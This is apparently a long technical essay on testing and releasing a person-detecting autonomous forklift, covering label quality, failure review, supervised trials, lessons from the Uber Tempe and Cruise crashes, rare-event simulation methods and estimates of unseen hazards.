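| Resolving disagreements | A senior annotator and somebody who knows warehouse work | The conflicting labels and the frames before and after | Use of a data set with unreliable labels | The final label and the reason for it |
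| Examining failures | Engineers from the model team and the safety team | Images, scores, and sensor and brake logs | Further trials of a version with an unexplained miss | A cause for each failure, or a note that nobody found one |
| Provoking failures | People from outside the development team | The finished truck and its requirements | The move to live trials | Every attempt, including those the model coped with |
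| Supervising trials | A trained supervisor and a second observer | The truck, its surroundings and its live detections | The truck at any moment, and the trial | Video, interventions and near misses |
| Deciding on release | A manager with no sales or delivery target | The results, the failure log and any objections | The sale | A signed decision about one version |

### Measuring agreement between annotators

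Annotators draw a box around every person in the test images, and the test score depends on those boxes. Suppose an annotator overlooks a worker behind a pallet. If the model misses him too, its output counts as correct, and if it detects him, the detection counts as a false alarm. Annotators should work without seeing the model's boxes, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. This tendency, known as automation bias, would lead them to repeat the misses that the test is supposed to find.

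Two people can check each other by labelling the same frames independently. Suppose two inspectors each mark 10% of 1,000 frames as containing a person, and they agree on 95% of the frames. That sounds good, but two inspectors who marked 10% of the frames at random would agree on 82% of them, mainly because both would leave most frames unmarked. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

- κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance
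- pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82
- κ = (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.72

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, each inspector saw somebody in 100 frames, but only 75 of those frames were the same for both. They disagreed about 50 of the 125 frames in which at least one of them saw somebody.

Kappa depends heavily on how common people are in the images. In every row of this table, the inspectors agree on 95% of frames.

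| Frames each inspector marks | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Frames both marked, as a share of those either marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.72 | 60% |
| 3% | 94% | 0.14 | 9% |

A single pass mark for kappa would therefore be hard to justify. It is more useful to calculate kappa separately for conditions such as crouching or dim light, and to look at the frames behind a low figure. (Fleiss's kappa is a similar measure for three or more annotators.)

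Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the inspectors are right. If the written rules don't mention people sitting on the floor, both inspectors might leave them out every time. The overlap between two inspectors gives a rough estimate of what both missed. If every marked frame shows somebody, each inspector found 75 of the 100 frames the other found. If they also miss people independently, about 133 frames should show a person, and both inspectors missed about eight of them. The number they both missed is probably higher, because a worker behind a pallet is hard for anybody to see.

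### Resolving disagreements

When annotators disagree about whether a frame contains a person, it seems better, for a safety function, to assume that it does until an adjudicator has examined it. A majority vote takes the least work, but two tired annotators can outvote the one who spotted a boot sticking out from behind a rack. The adjudicator should see the neighbouring frames too, since someone half hidden in one may be in plain view a second later.

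Some disagreements come from unclear rules. Annotators may not know whether to mark a worker's reflection in a window, or a worker on the far side of a wire fence. The adjudicator then has to change the rule, and the annotators have to relabel every affected frame, including those on which they happened to agree.

Some images have no clear answer, and leaving them out of the test makes the score look better. They are often the dim or half-hidden cases that most need testing. The manufacturer can keep them as a separate group and report the results with and without them.

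### Label errors in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program compared the labels with a model's predictions and flagged likely mistakes. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples in the two largest sets. Each worker chose the original label, the program's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted an error if fewer than three workers supported the original label.

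The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of a dataset's labels were wrong, with rates from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, the workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of 50,000 images, or about 6%. For 598 of these, no answer won a majority among the workers. The error rates are minimums, because nobody checked the examples that the program didn't flag.

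Correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, another set of images, so the paper's title somewhat overstates its results. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. They had apparently learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. If the originally mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent in ImageNet, a small model called ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A company that tested only against the original labels could then choose the wrong model. This could well happen with warehouse images, which may have worse labels than a famous benchmark.

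Label errors matter even more for a claim about a very low miss rate. If 3.3% of the forklift's 3,000 test encounters were mislabelled, there would be 99 errors in a test that allows no misses. Engineers will naturally check the label whenever the model appears to have missed somebody, and will correct some of those labels in the model's favour. They have no such reason to check the frames the model apparently got right, although some may show a person the annotators and the model overlooked. To avoid biasing the score, they also need to recheck a random sample of the apparent successes.

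### Examining failures

When the model misses a person, engineers can check whether the person was visible in the raw image, then check the model's score, the threshold, the zone check and the brake command. An engineer from the model team may be best at explaining a low score, while a safety engineer is more likely to ask how far the truck would have travelled. A warehouse worker might recognise that a pose described as unusual is how people there normally pick up a dropped scanner.

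The team can stop investigating too soon if it accepts the first plausible explanation. If it blames dust on the lens, it should clean the lens and repeat the scene. If the model still misses the worker, dust was not the cause, or not the only one. The team should also look at encounters that the model barely passed. Detecting a worker in exactly three frames out of five meets the forklift's requirement, but one more missed frame would have failed it.

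Engineers also need to count failures by cause. If forty missed frames all show the same worker in the same rain cape, they would log one entry and search for other people in rain capes. An unexplained miss should stay open in the log until the release decision, because closing it as a "one-off" would hide it from the person making that decision.

### Trying to provoke new failures

Failure review only covers scenes that somebody thought to film, so people from outside the development team should then look for scenes that were missed, using the truck's requirements and a box of props. They might put a dummy in a rain cape behind shrink-wrap, roll it out from between two parked trucks, or dress it in the colour of the racking. Warehouse workers are useful for this because they know the shortcuts people actually take.

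Real people can take part when the truck's drive is disabled, but tests with a moving truck need dummies. The team should record every attempt, including the tricks that did not work. A list of 12 successful tricks means little unless readers know whether the testers tried 20 or 2,000, and the next team needs to know what has already been covered. The testers should also be able to block live trials until someone has dealt with a serious failure. If they can only submit suggestions, the developers may leave the awkward ones until after release.

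### Blind trials at Toyota Research Institute

Testers can influence a trial without meaning to. Someone who hopes a new model is better may place an object a little more conveniently, or give the robot a few more seconds to finish. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent this. The researchers tested whether a two-armed robot learns a task better if its model has first trained on many other tasks. This earlier training used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations.

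The study includes 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. For each real task, the researchers ran every model 50 times in each set of conditions. They grouped the trials so that the models ran in random order from the same starting scene. The robot's operator didn't know which model was in control and used a transparent overlay on the camera image to put the objects back in place. Evaluators then answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.

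Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world trials, a total that includes some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of cases and with the answers to the detailed questions in 6.25%. The records are accurate enough to compare success rates of around 50%, which the researchers were aiming for, but far from accurate enough to count misses at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

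Models trained on many tasks and then on the task being tested did better, when results were combined across tasks, than models trained on that task alone. They needed only a third to a fifth as much task-specific data to do equally well. Their advantage was clearest when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks included in the earlier training, they did significantly better on three in ordinary conditions and on ten after the researchers changed things such as the lighting, cameras and textures. Models trained on many tasks but given no extra training on the task being tested had mixed results.

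Watching the failures was also useful. One model succeeded at turning a cup upside down in only 33.5% of trials, and in 89 of 200 trials the robot never left its starting position. On another task, robots did better in reality than in simulation, perhaps because the simulation stopped too early. When the researchers cut off the real trials at the same time limit, the success rate fell to about the level seen in simulation.

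The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. A rough calculation supports this. If two models each succeed half the time, the difference between their scores over 50 trials each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so even a gap of nearly 20 points could easily be luck. Blinding doesn't prevent every mistake. After the trials, the team discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real-world tests would have cost too much, so they ran a smaller check in simulation. Correct scaling made little difference in ordinary conditions but improved results in altered ones.

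The study compares training methods and does not test whether the robots are safe near people, but a forklift maker could copy its procedure, with one exception. The person who stages the encounters shouldn't know whether the truck is running the old or new model, but the person at the stop button should know about anything that makes the new model more dangerous.

### From shadow mode to restricted operation

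The first live test can be in shadow mode, in which the model runs on a truck's live camera images but does not control the brakes. A person drives as usual while the truck records what the model would have done. An eight-hour shift produces 288,000 frames but only about 32 encounters. Whoever looks for those encounters can't rely on the model's own detections, because they leave out the people it missed. A separate laser scanner can pick out moments when something was close behind the truck, and annotators can check a random sample of the rest.

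When engineers compare the model with the driver, they can investigate cases where the driver braked and the model would not have, but they learn nothing from cases where neither reacted. Shadow mode also can't show how people will behave around a truck that brakes for them, and they may well start walking closer to it.

The model can next control the brakes in a closed yard with dummies, then in one aisle at low speed, with trained staff and a supervisor ready to intervene. Low speed gives the supervisor time to react. At 2 metres a second, a heavily loaded truck on a slippery floor travels 1.6 metres before a working system applies the brakes, and another 2 metres while stopping. If a person is 4 metres away when the system should detect them, the supervisor can't see that it has failed until the truck is 2.4 metres from the person. That leaves 0.2 seconds, which is too little time to react.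 At 1 metre a second, the truck needs only half a metre to brake, and the supervisor has 2.7 seconds, less any delay in the brakes.

If the supervisor presses the button earlier, nobody finds out whether the truck would have stopped by itself. Engineers should replay each intervention in simulation and count it as a miss if they are still unsure. Tests in which the model has to stop the truck from full speed are better done in the closed yard.

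Before each stage, the team should write down the conditions for expanding or ending the trial. Anyone on the warehouse floor should be able to stop the truck, but if the model fails to detect a person, only somebody outside the development team should be able to restart the trial.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually detailed record of this supervised trial.

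| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Changes the classification to unknown object | |
| 4.2 | Changes it to vehicle | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Changes it to bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Changes it to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | |
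| 1.2 | Changes it to bicycle, directly in the car's path, and begins a one-second delay | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The system had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but it discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, though operators regularly met them and Uber's own training course prepared operators for them.

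Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to intervene during the delay, but the car didn't alert her when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated its braking system on 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

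The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Records showed that this operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and that she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no such activity, which is why it is worth keeping records that don't depend on anybody's memory.

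### Why supervision fails

The NTSB ruled out tiredness as a factor in the Tempe crash. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and had had the chance to sleep for seven hours. The NTSB still criticised Uber's lack of a dedicated policy on managing fatigue as a sign of a weak safety culture. After the crash, the company introduced such a policy and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. Limits like these would probably not have saved Herzberg, but they make sense for anyone watching a forklift or labelling images.

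The NTSB instead blamed automation complacency, a decline in monitoring that comes from trusting an automated system too much. It cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Improving the forklift's model therefore makes supervision harder. With four encounters an hour and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a supervisor would see about one miss every six working weeks, and few people could stay alert for that long between misses.

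Commercial decisions can make this worse. About five months before the crash, Uber replaced its two-person crews with a single operator so it could run more cars. Uber had installed a tablet to make logging events easier, but the remaining operator now had to take her eyes off the road to use it, and nobody sat beside her to notice the phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

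Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Those cases could have prompted regular checks, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. That operator had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

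Reviewers who share the developers' assumptions can also miss problems. If they all think of a pedestrian as somebody on a crosswalk, they may find that the software meets its requirements even though it doesn't account for people who cross elsewhere. The operators who had met such people knew about them, but had no effective way to get that knowledge into the design. A forklift maker could make the same mistake if its engineers assumed that people always keep to the marked walkways.

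### Green's critique of human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies on algorithms such as those that advise judges and welfare agencies. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies ask for. The policies may do harm by giving a false sense of security, making flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and letting vendors and agencies blame low-level operators for the results.

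The Tempe crash fits this argument rather well. Uber relied on one person to make up for its system's known limits, without evidence that she could. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors, but it addressed all six recommendations to organisations.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His critique therefore applies much more directly to the supervisor at the stop button than to the engineers who examine failures. The evidence about judges and welfare offices also may not fully apply to warehouses, where a supervisor can see the truck and the person behind it. But the NTSB's review of research on monitoring in aviation and industry reaches a conclusion similar to Green's.

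Green opposes leaving algorithms to decide without human oversight. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. A manufacturer could adopt the first step by staging failures and measuring how often supervisors intervene in time. If they do so in 70% of the failures, the manufacturer can't count them as a reliable last defence in its safety case.

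Planting failures is one way to measure how well reviewers and supervisors catch them. Suppose a coordinator secretly puts 50 wrong labels into a test set, and the reviewers find 40 of them, along with 24 real errors. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, the reviewers catch 80%, which suggests that there were 30 real errors and six remain. To test supervisors, the coordinator could switch off the detector without warning on a closed course and send a dummy behind the truck. Surprise is important because people on a training course expect trouble. Uber's trainees practised with motorised dummies on a closed course, but after the crash, an external review recommended unannounced checks on operators.

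There is still little evidence that better oversight reduces accidents. Toyota Research Institute's independent checkers found scoring mistakes, which shows that a second check is useful for measurement. Uber returned to two operators and added cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that this began to address the problem. But Uber also reactivated Volvo's emergency braking, removed the delay and resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. Even a perfect record there would not show how much the second operator had helped, because the lower speed alone gives everyone more time to react.

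### Deciding on release

The person who decides on release should have criteria set before the final test. For the forklift, these might include the number of encounters, the number of misses allowed for each posture and site, the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and a rule that every miss within 4 metres must be explained. Without such criteria, people can look for reasons to ignore a disappointing result, such as claiming that the label was wrong or that warehouse E was unusually cold.

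Sometimes the label was wrong, and an adjudicator who doesn't know what the model did should decide whether to change it. If the final test allowed no misses and one remains after any correction, the truck has failed, even if its launch is already scheduled. The manufacturer then needs a new test rather than a longer version of the failed one.

The manager might approve the truck for some uses and refuse it for others, for example allowing it in dry indoor warehouses at 1 metre a second but not in loading yards, provided the truck or the site can enforce those limits. The signed record should identify the exact model, camera, threshold and software, list the remaining doubts, and include the objections of anyone who disagreed. An independent assessor may examine the same file before sale, and the people who monitor the trucks afterwards will need it to recognise problems that someone had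 predicted.

Authority to refuse a release has to exist in practice as well as on the organisation chart. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The division later set up an independent safety department under experienced staff. At the forklift maker, the release manager should be able to refuse a release because the evidence is incomplete, without having to prove that the truck is dangerous. Any senior executive who overrules the refusal should have to put the reasons in writing and sign them.

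A manager who has approved all 40 versions submitted may have received excellent work from colleagues, or may have no real power to reject a version. To find out which, the company can plant a failure at this step too, by submitting a release file that breaks one of the criteria.

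## Rare and unforeseen conditions

A release file can meet every criterion and still cover only scenes that somebody staged, filmed or simulated. Some scenes are missing because they are rare. Engineers can describe a worker in a rain cape crouching in front of a sunlit loading door, but a test truck might run for years before one appeared behind it. Other scenes are missing because nobody has thought of them, so engineers cannot describe them in advance.

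Simulation helps engineers test the scenes they can describe, since a simulator can produce a rare scene as easily as a common one and a simulated collision hurts nobody. Engineers can at best estimate how often scenes that nobody has described will occur.

### What random simulation costs

The simplest simulator generates encounters at random, in the same proportions as a real warehouse, and counts the collisions. If each run has a probability *p* of failure, *n* runs produce about *np* failures, and chance moves that count up or down by about √(np). The relative standard error is therefore:

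√(np) ÷ np = 1 ÷ √(np)

To bring the estimate's relative standard error down to 10%, the engineers need 100 expected misses (*np* = 100), which means 100 ÷ *p* runs. For the forklift, performance level d allowed about one miss in 4 million encounters, so measuring a rate that low takes 400 million runs. At ten seconds of computing per run, that is about 127 years on one computer, or 46 days on a thousand.

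Nearly all of those runs show a truck stopping a safe distance behind an upright worker. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, argues that random testing in general may use almost its whole budget on safe cases that reveal nothing.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can make the simulator produce difficult scenes far more often than they really occur, then correct for this in the arithmetic. This is called importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of scene *x* in a real warehouse and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Each run gets a weight, and the weights of the failed runs give the estimate:

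- w(x) = f(x) ÷ q(x)
- estimated p = (sum of w(x) over the failed runs) ÷ n

If the simulator shows a scene a thousand times more often than it occurs in real use, that scene gets a thousandth of the weight. The weighted average is then unbiased, provided that q(x), the simulator's probability of showing scene x, is above zero wherever the model can fail.

Suppose one real encounter in 10,000 involves a crouching worker against glare, and the engineers make this half of all their simulated runs. To correct for this, they give each of those runs a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 and each ordinary run a weight of about 2. In 4,000 runs, the model misses 100 of the 2,000 crouching workers and nobody else. The estimated miss rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 4,000, or one miss in 200,000 encounters, with a relative error of about 10%. Plain random simulation would need 20 million runs to reach the same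 relative error.

The saving depends on the engineers having guessed correctly where the model fails. If the model also misses people who stand right beside a rack upright, and this causes one miss in every 100,000 ordinary encounters, the 2,000 ordinary runs have a 98% chance of containing no such miss. The engineers would then report one miss in 200,000 when the true rate is three times as high. Nothing in their results would look wrong, because they calculate the 10% error from only the failures they found. In the other 2% of cases, a single miss with a weight of 2 would multiply the estimate by a hundred. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that some popular techniques for speeding up black-box tests can dangerously underestimate how often a rare failure happens, with no diagnostic sign that the estimate is too low.

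Adaptive versions try to reduce the guesswork. The simulator starts with a broad mix of scenes, finds those that came closest to failure, shifts the mix towards them and repeats. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) tried this on automated braking, which is close to the forklift's task. It used perception error models, which describe statistically how often and how badly a detector goes wrong in different situations, so it didn't need to render a realistic image for every frame. It also used these models to choose which detection errors to simulate more often. The method estimated rare failure probabilities efficiently and learned to generate a high share of likely failures. A forklift maker could build such an error model from its test results, although a few thousand test frames contain little information about the rarest errors.

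Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure through a series of more common events. The simulator runs 1,000 random encounters and keeps the 100 in which the truck came closest to the worker. It makes small random changes to these, accepting or rejecting each change so that scenes still appear in proportion to their likelihood, until it has 1,000 encounters at least as close as the hundredth. It then keeps the closest 100 of these and repeats the process. If the 100 encounters kept in the sixth round are exactly those that end in a collision, the probability of a collision is about (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. This takes about 6,000 runs instead of 100 million, but the estimate is less precise because the altered runs resemble one another.

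Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods for self-driving systems, said they already used techniques similar to subset simulation but struggled with scenarios that have many variables. Subset simulation is probably also weak at testing learned detectors, because it needs near misses to lead it towards collisions, and a detector can suddenly stop detecting a worker without a near miss first.

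### Adaptive stress testing

Sometimes engineers mainly want to find a failure so they can fix it, and don't need its exact probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) calls the search for individual failures *falsification* and distinguishes it from estimating how often failures happen. Falsification by itself can produce absurd scenarios, such as a worker sprinting backwards into the truck while the camera loses every other frame.

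Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of just any failure. For the forklift, it could work like this:

1. The engineers define the failure as the truck touching a worker. They list the disturbances that the search may introduce, such as a change in the worker's direction or a burst of glare, and give each a probability.
2. The simulator starts an encounter. Every tenth of a second, a search algorithm chooses a disturbance, and the truck's own software responds as it normally would.
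3. Each choice adds the logarithm of its probability to the run's score. These logarithms are negative, so unlikely disturbances lower the score more.
4. A run that ends without a collision also loses a large number of points, and more if the truck never came near the worker.
5. The algorithm repeats this over thousands of runs, using reinforcement learning to favour choices that led to high scores. The engineers then watch the best-scoring collisions.

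Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the most likely route to a collision gets the highest score. A worker stopping suddenly (probability 0.01) during two bursts of glare (0.1 each) scores ln(0.0001) = −9.2. Five random misses in a row, at 5% each, score −15.0, so the search ranks them below the sudden stop in glare.

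The algorithm needs no knowledge of how the truck's software works. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, to look for the most likely mid-air near misses. The paper also describes a differential version, which searches for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. After retraining a model, a forklift maker could use this version to look for situations the new model handles worse than the old one.

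*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) argues that the most likely failure also gives a bound, because every other failure is at most as likely. This bound applies to each failure separately but barely constrains their combined probability. If the most likely route to a collision has a probability of one in 10 million, 100,000 other routes could each be nearly as likely, and together they would cause a collision about once in 100 encounters. The bound also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, which reinforcement learning can't guarantee.

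The rarity of collisions also slows learning, because most runs contain almost no information about them. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes giving the algorithm feedback on risk at every step rather than only after a crash. It cites dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2023, as evidence that learning methods can expose failures in self-driving cars. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to the design of test environments. A warehouse has fewer vehicles and lower speeds than a road, which should make the search easier, but a forklift maker still has to simulate the many ways in which a person can be hard to recognise.

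### When the simulator is wrong

All these methods estimate how often the truck fails in the simulator, so extra runs can't correct errors in the simulator itself. If a worker crouching against glare appears in one real encounter in 1,000 but only one simulated encounter in 10,000, the true miss rate in the earlier example is ten times the estimate.

Human behaviour in unusual moments is especially hard to model accurately. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fitted a single type of curve to several driving datasets from different continents, covering both common behaviour and rare, dangerous extremes. Simulated crash rates based on this curve were consistent with real ones. This is encouraging for road vehicles, where simulations can be checked against official crash statistics, but a forklift maker with a new product has no such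 statistics.

Things that the simulator can't show at all may matter more. If they make up a share *u* of real encounters, then:

real miss rate = (1 − u) × (miss rate in the simulator) + u × (miss rate in everything else)

Suppose the simulator covers 99.9% of what happens in warehouses, and the model's miss rate in those conditions is one in 4 million. If the model misses 1% of people in the remaining 0.1%, perhaps because the graphics don't reproduce how lamps reflect off wet concrete, its real miss rate is about one in 98,000. That is about forty times the level d limit, and nearly all the misses come from scenes outside the simulator.

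Engineers can partly check the simulator's accuracy by restaging simulated failures with a dummy on a test track. If the truck also fails to detect the dummy there, the failure was probably real. They should restage a random selection of simulated successes too, because restaging only failures can't show where the simulator is too lenient. Even so, a few hundred restaged successes can't confirm a failure rate of one in millions. Simulation therefore seems much more useful for finding faults than for proving that few remain.

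### Inputs that nobody had to imagine

In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the same drawback for closed test tracks and simulation: both test only things somebody has thought of.

Tests can partly cover conditions that nobody foresaw. Koopman describes a tool that intercepts messages inside a robot or vehicle and replaces some of the values with exceptional ones, while a monitor checks whether the machine breaks a safety rule. Testers don't have to work out why a clock might run backwards or a sensor might report infinity. Such tests have uncovered crashes, hangs and failures to reject stale data. In one case, sending a robot an infinite joint angle made it windmill dangerously. These faults are in ordinary code, but every learned model is surrounded by such code.

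Testing a detector on random combinations of people and backgrounds can also reveal unforeseen failures. Koopman shows a detector missing a person next to a light pole and another person in front of a dark vehicle, neither of which is an obvious hazard to list. But the generator only combines the poles, people and vehicles that someone gave it.

### Estimating how much nobody has seen

A log of past events contains some information about events that aren't in it. Suppose engineers have sorted 50,000 encounters into kinds, and 100 of those kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

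chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (events logged) = 100 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2%

Of the 50,000 encounters in the log, 100 were the only one of their kind. An encounter picked at random from the log therefore has a 0.2% chance of being of a kind not found among the other 49,999. The next encounter is in almost the same position, so 0.2% is also an estimate of the chance that it will be of a new kind. If kind *k* has probability pₖ, the expected value of this estimate after *N* encounters is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)^(N−1) over all kinds. The true expected chance of a new kind is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)^N, which is very slightly smaller.

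At four encounters an hour, a 0.2% chance that an encounter is of a new kind means one such encounter about every 125 hours. Most of these may be harmless. But if the model misses one person in ten in unfamiliar kinds of encounter, these alone cause one miss per 5,000 encounters overall, 800 times as often as level d allows. To bring this source of misses within the limit, kinds seen only once would have to fall to about one per 400,000 logged encounters.

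The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that the mix of kinds stays the same, but neither is quite true of a warehouse. If a worker in an odd costume walks behind the truck six times in an afternoon, the costume no longer counts as a kind seen once, even though only he ever wore it. Counting each kind at most once per site per day would help. The mix also changes with the seasons and the customers. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of self-driving cars, that every change in the surroundings and every software update could invalidate previous experience.

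As in shadow mode, engineers can't rely on the model's own detections to compile the log, or the estimate will be too low.

The estimate also depends on how the engineers define a kind, just as combinatorial coverage depends on the choice of factors and levels. If they record only posture, 50,000 encounters might contain no kind that appears just once, and the estimate would be zero. If they record posture, clothing, lighting, load and the pattern on the floor, almost every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The 0.2% figure therefore means little without the list of categories. The engineers should choose these categories in advance, based on differences that could plausibly affect the detector.

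### Ten hazards or ten thousand

The benefit of fixing a newly discovered hazard depends on how many others there are. Koopman illustrates this with two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The same argument applies to two forklifts that each fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours. The first has ten hazards, each causing a failure once in 100,000 hours. The second has 10,000 hazards, each causing a failure once in 100 million hours. The manufacturer tests each design for a million hours.

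| | Ten hazards | 10,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during the test | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different hazards seen | 10 | about 100 |
| Hazards seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 99 |
| Risk removed by fixing one hazard | 10% | 0.01% |
| Risk removed by fixing every hazard seen | practically all | about 1% |
| Average time between failures afterwards | no known hazards left | about 10,100 hours |

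The two trucks start with the same failure rate, and the engineers do at least as much work on the second, but its failure rate hardly changes. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post with the abstract of Koopman's paper on the subject, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make self-driving cars acceptably safe. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to the grand prize in a lottery, which an ordinary sample of tickets probably won't include.

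The manufacturer can tell whether it has the truck with ten hazards or the one with 10,000 by checking whether failures repeat. Ten hazards cause the same failures again and again, but with 10,000 nearly every failure is new, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next one will also be new is about 99%. A failure log with no repeats is therefore a bad sign, even if the engineers have closed every entry.

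Koopman's arithmetic treats each hazard as separate, which is probably the weakest part of his argument. Suppose the 10,000 hazards fall into 50 families of 200, and a fix for one member works for the whole family. A million hours of testing would reveal about 43 of the 50 families, and fixing them would remove 86% of the risk instead of 1%. Koopman accepts that generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situations will help, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. How much testing helps therefore depends heavily on whether fixes generalise, for example whether training the detector on workers in rain caps also teaches it to detect workers under tarpaulins. Engineers can test that by holding back some members of each family from training. The arithmetic also makes the optimistic assumption that every fix works and breaks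 nothing else.

### The Cruise crash

A driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise encountered an unforeseen situation in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

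Two things went wrong. Before the impact, the car had a clear view of the woman. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software then checked whether she or the Nissan might cross the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other. In an analysis that Cruise (2024) released with its lawyers' report, the engineering firm Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent also concludes that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, since the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

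The system wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, which required the car to pull over. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it should have stayed where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the system didn't recognize its position as a proper place to stop. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking.

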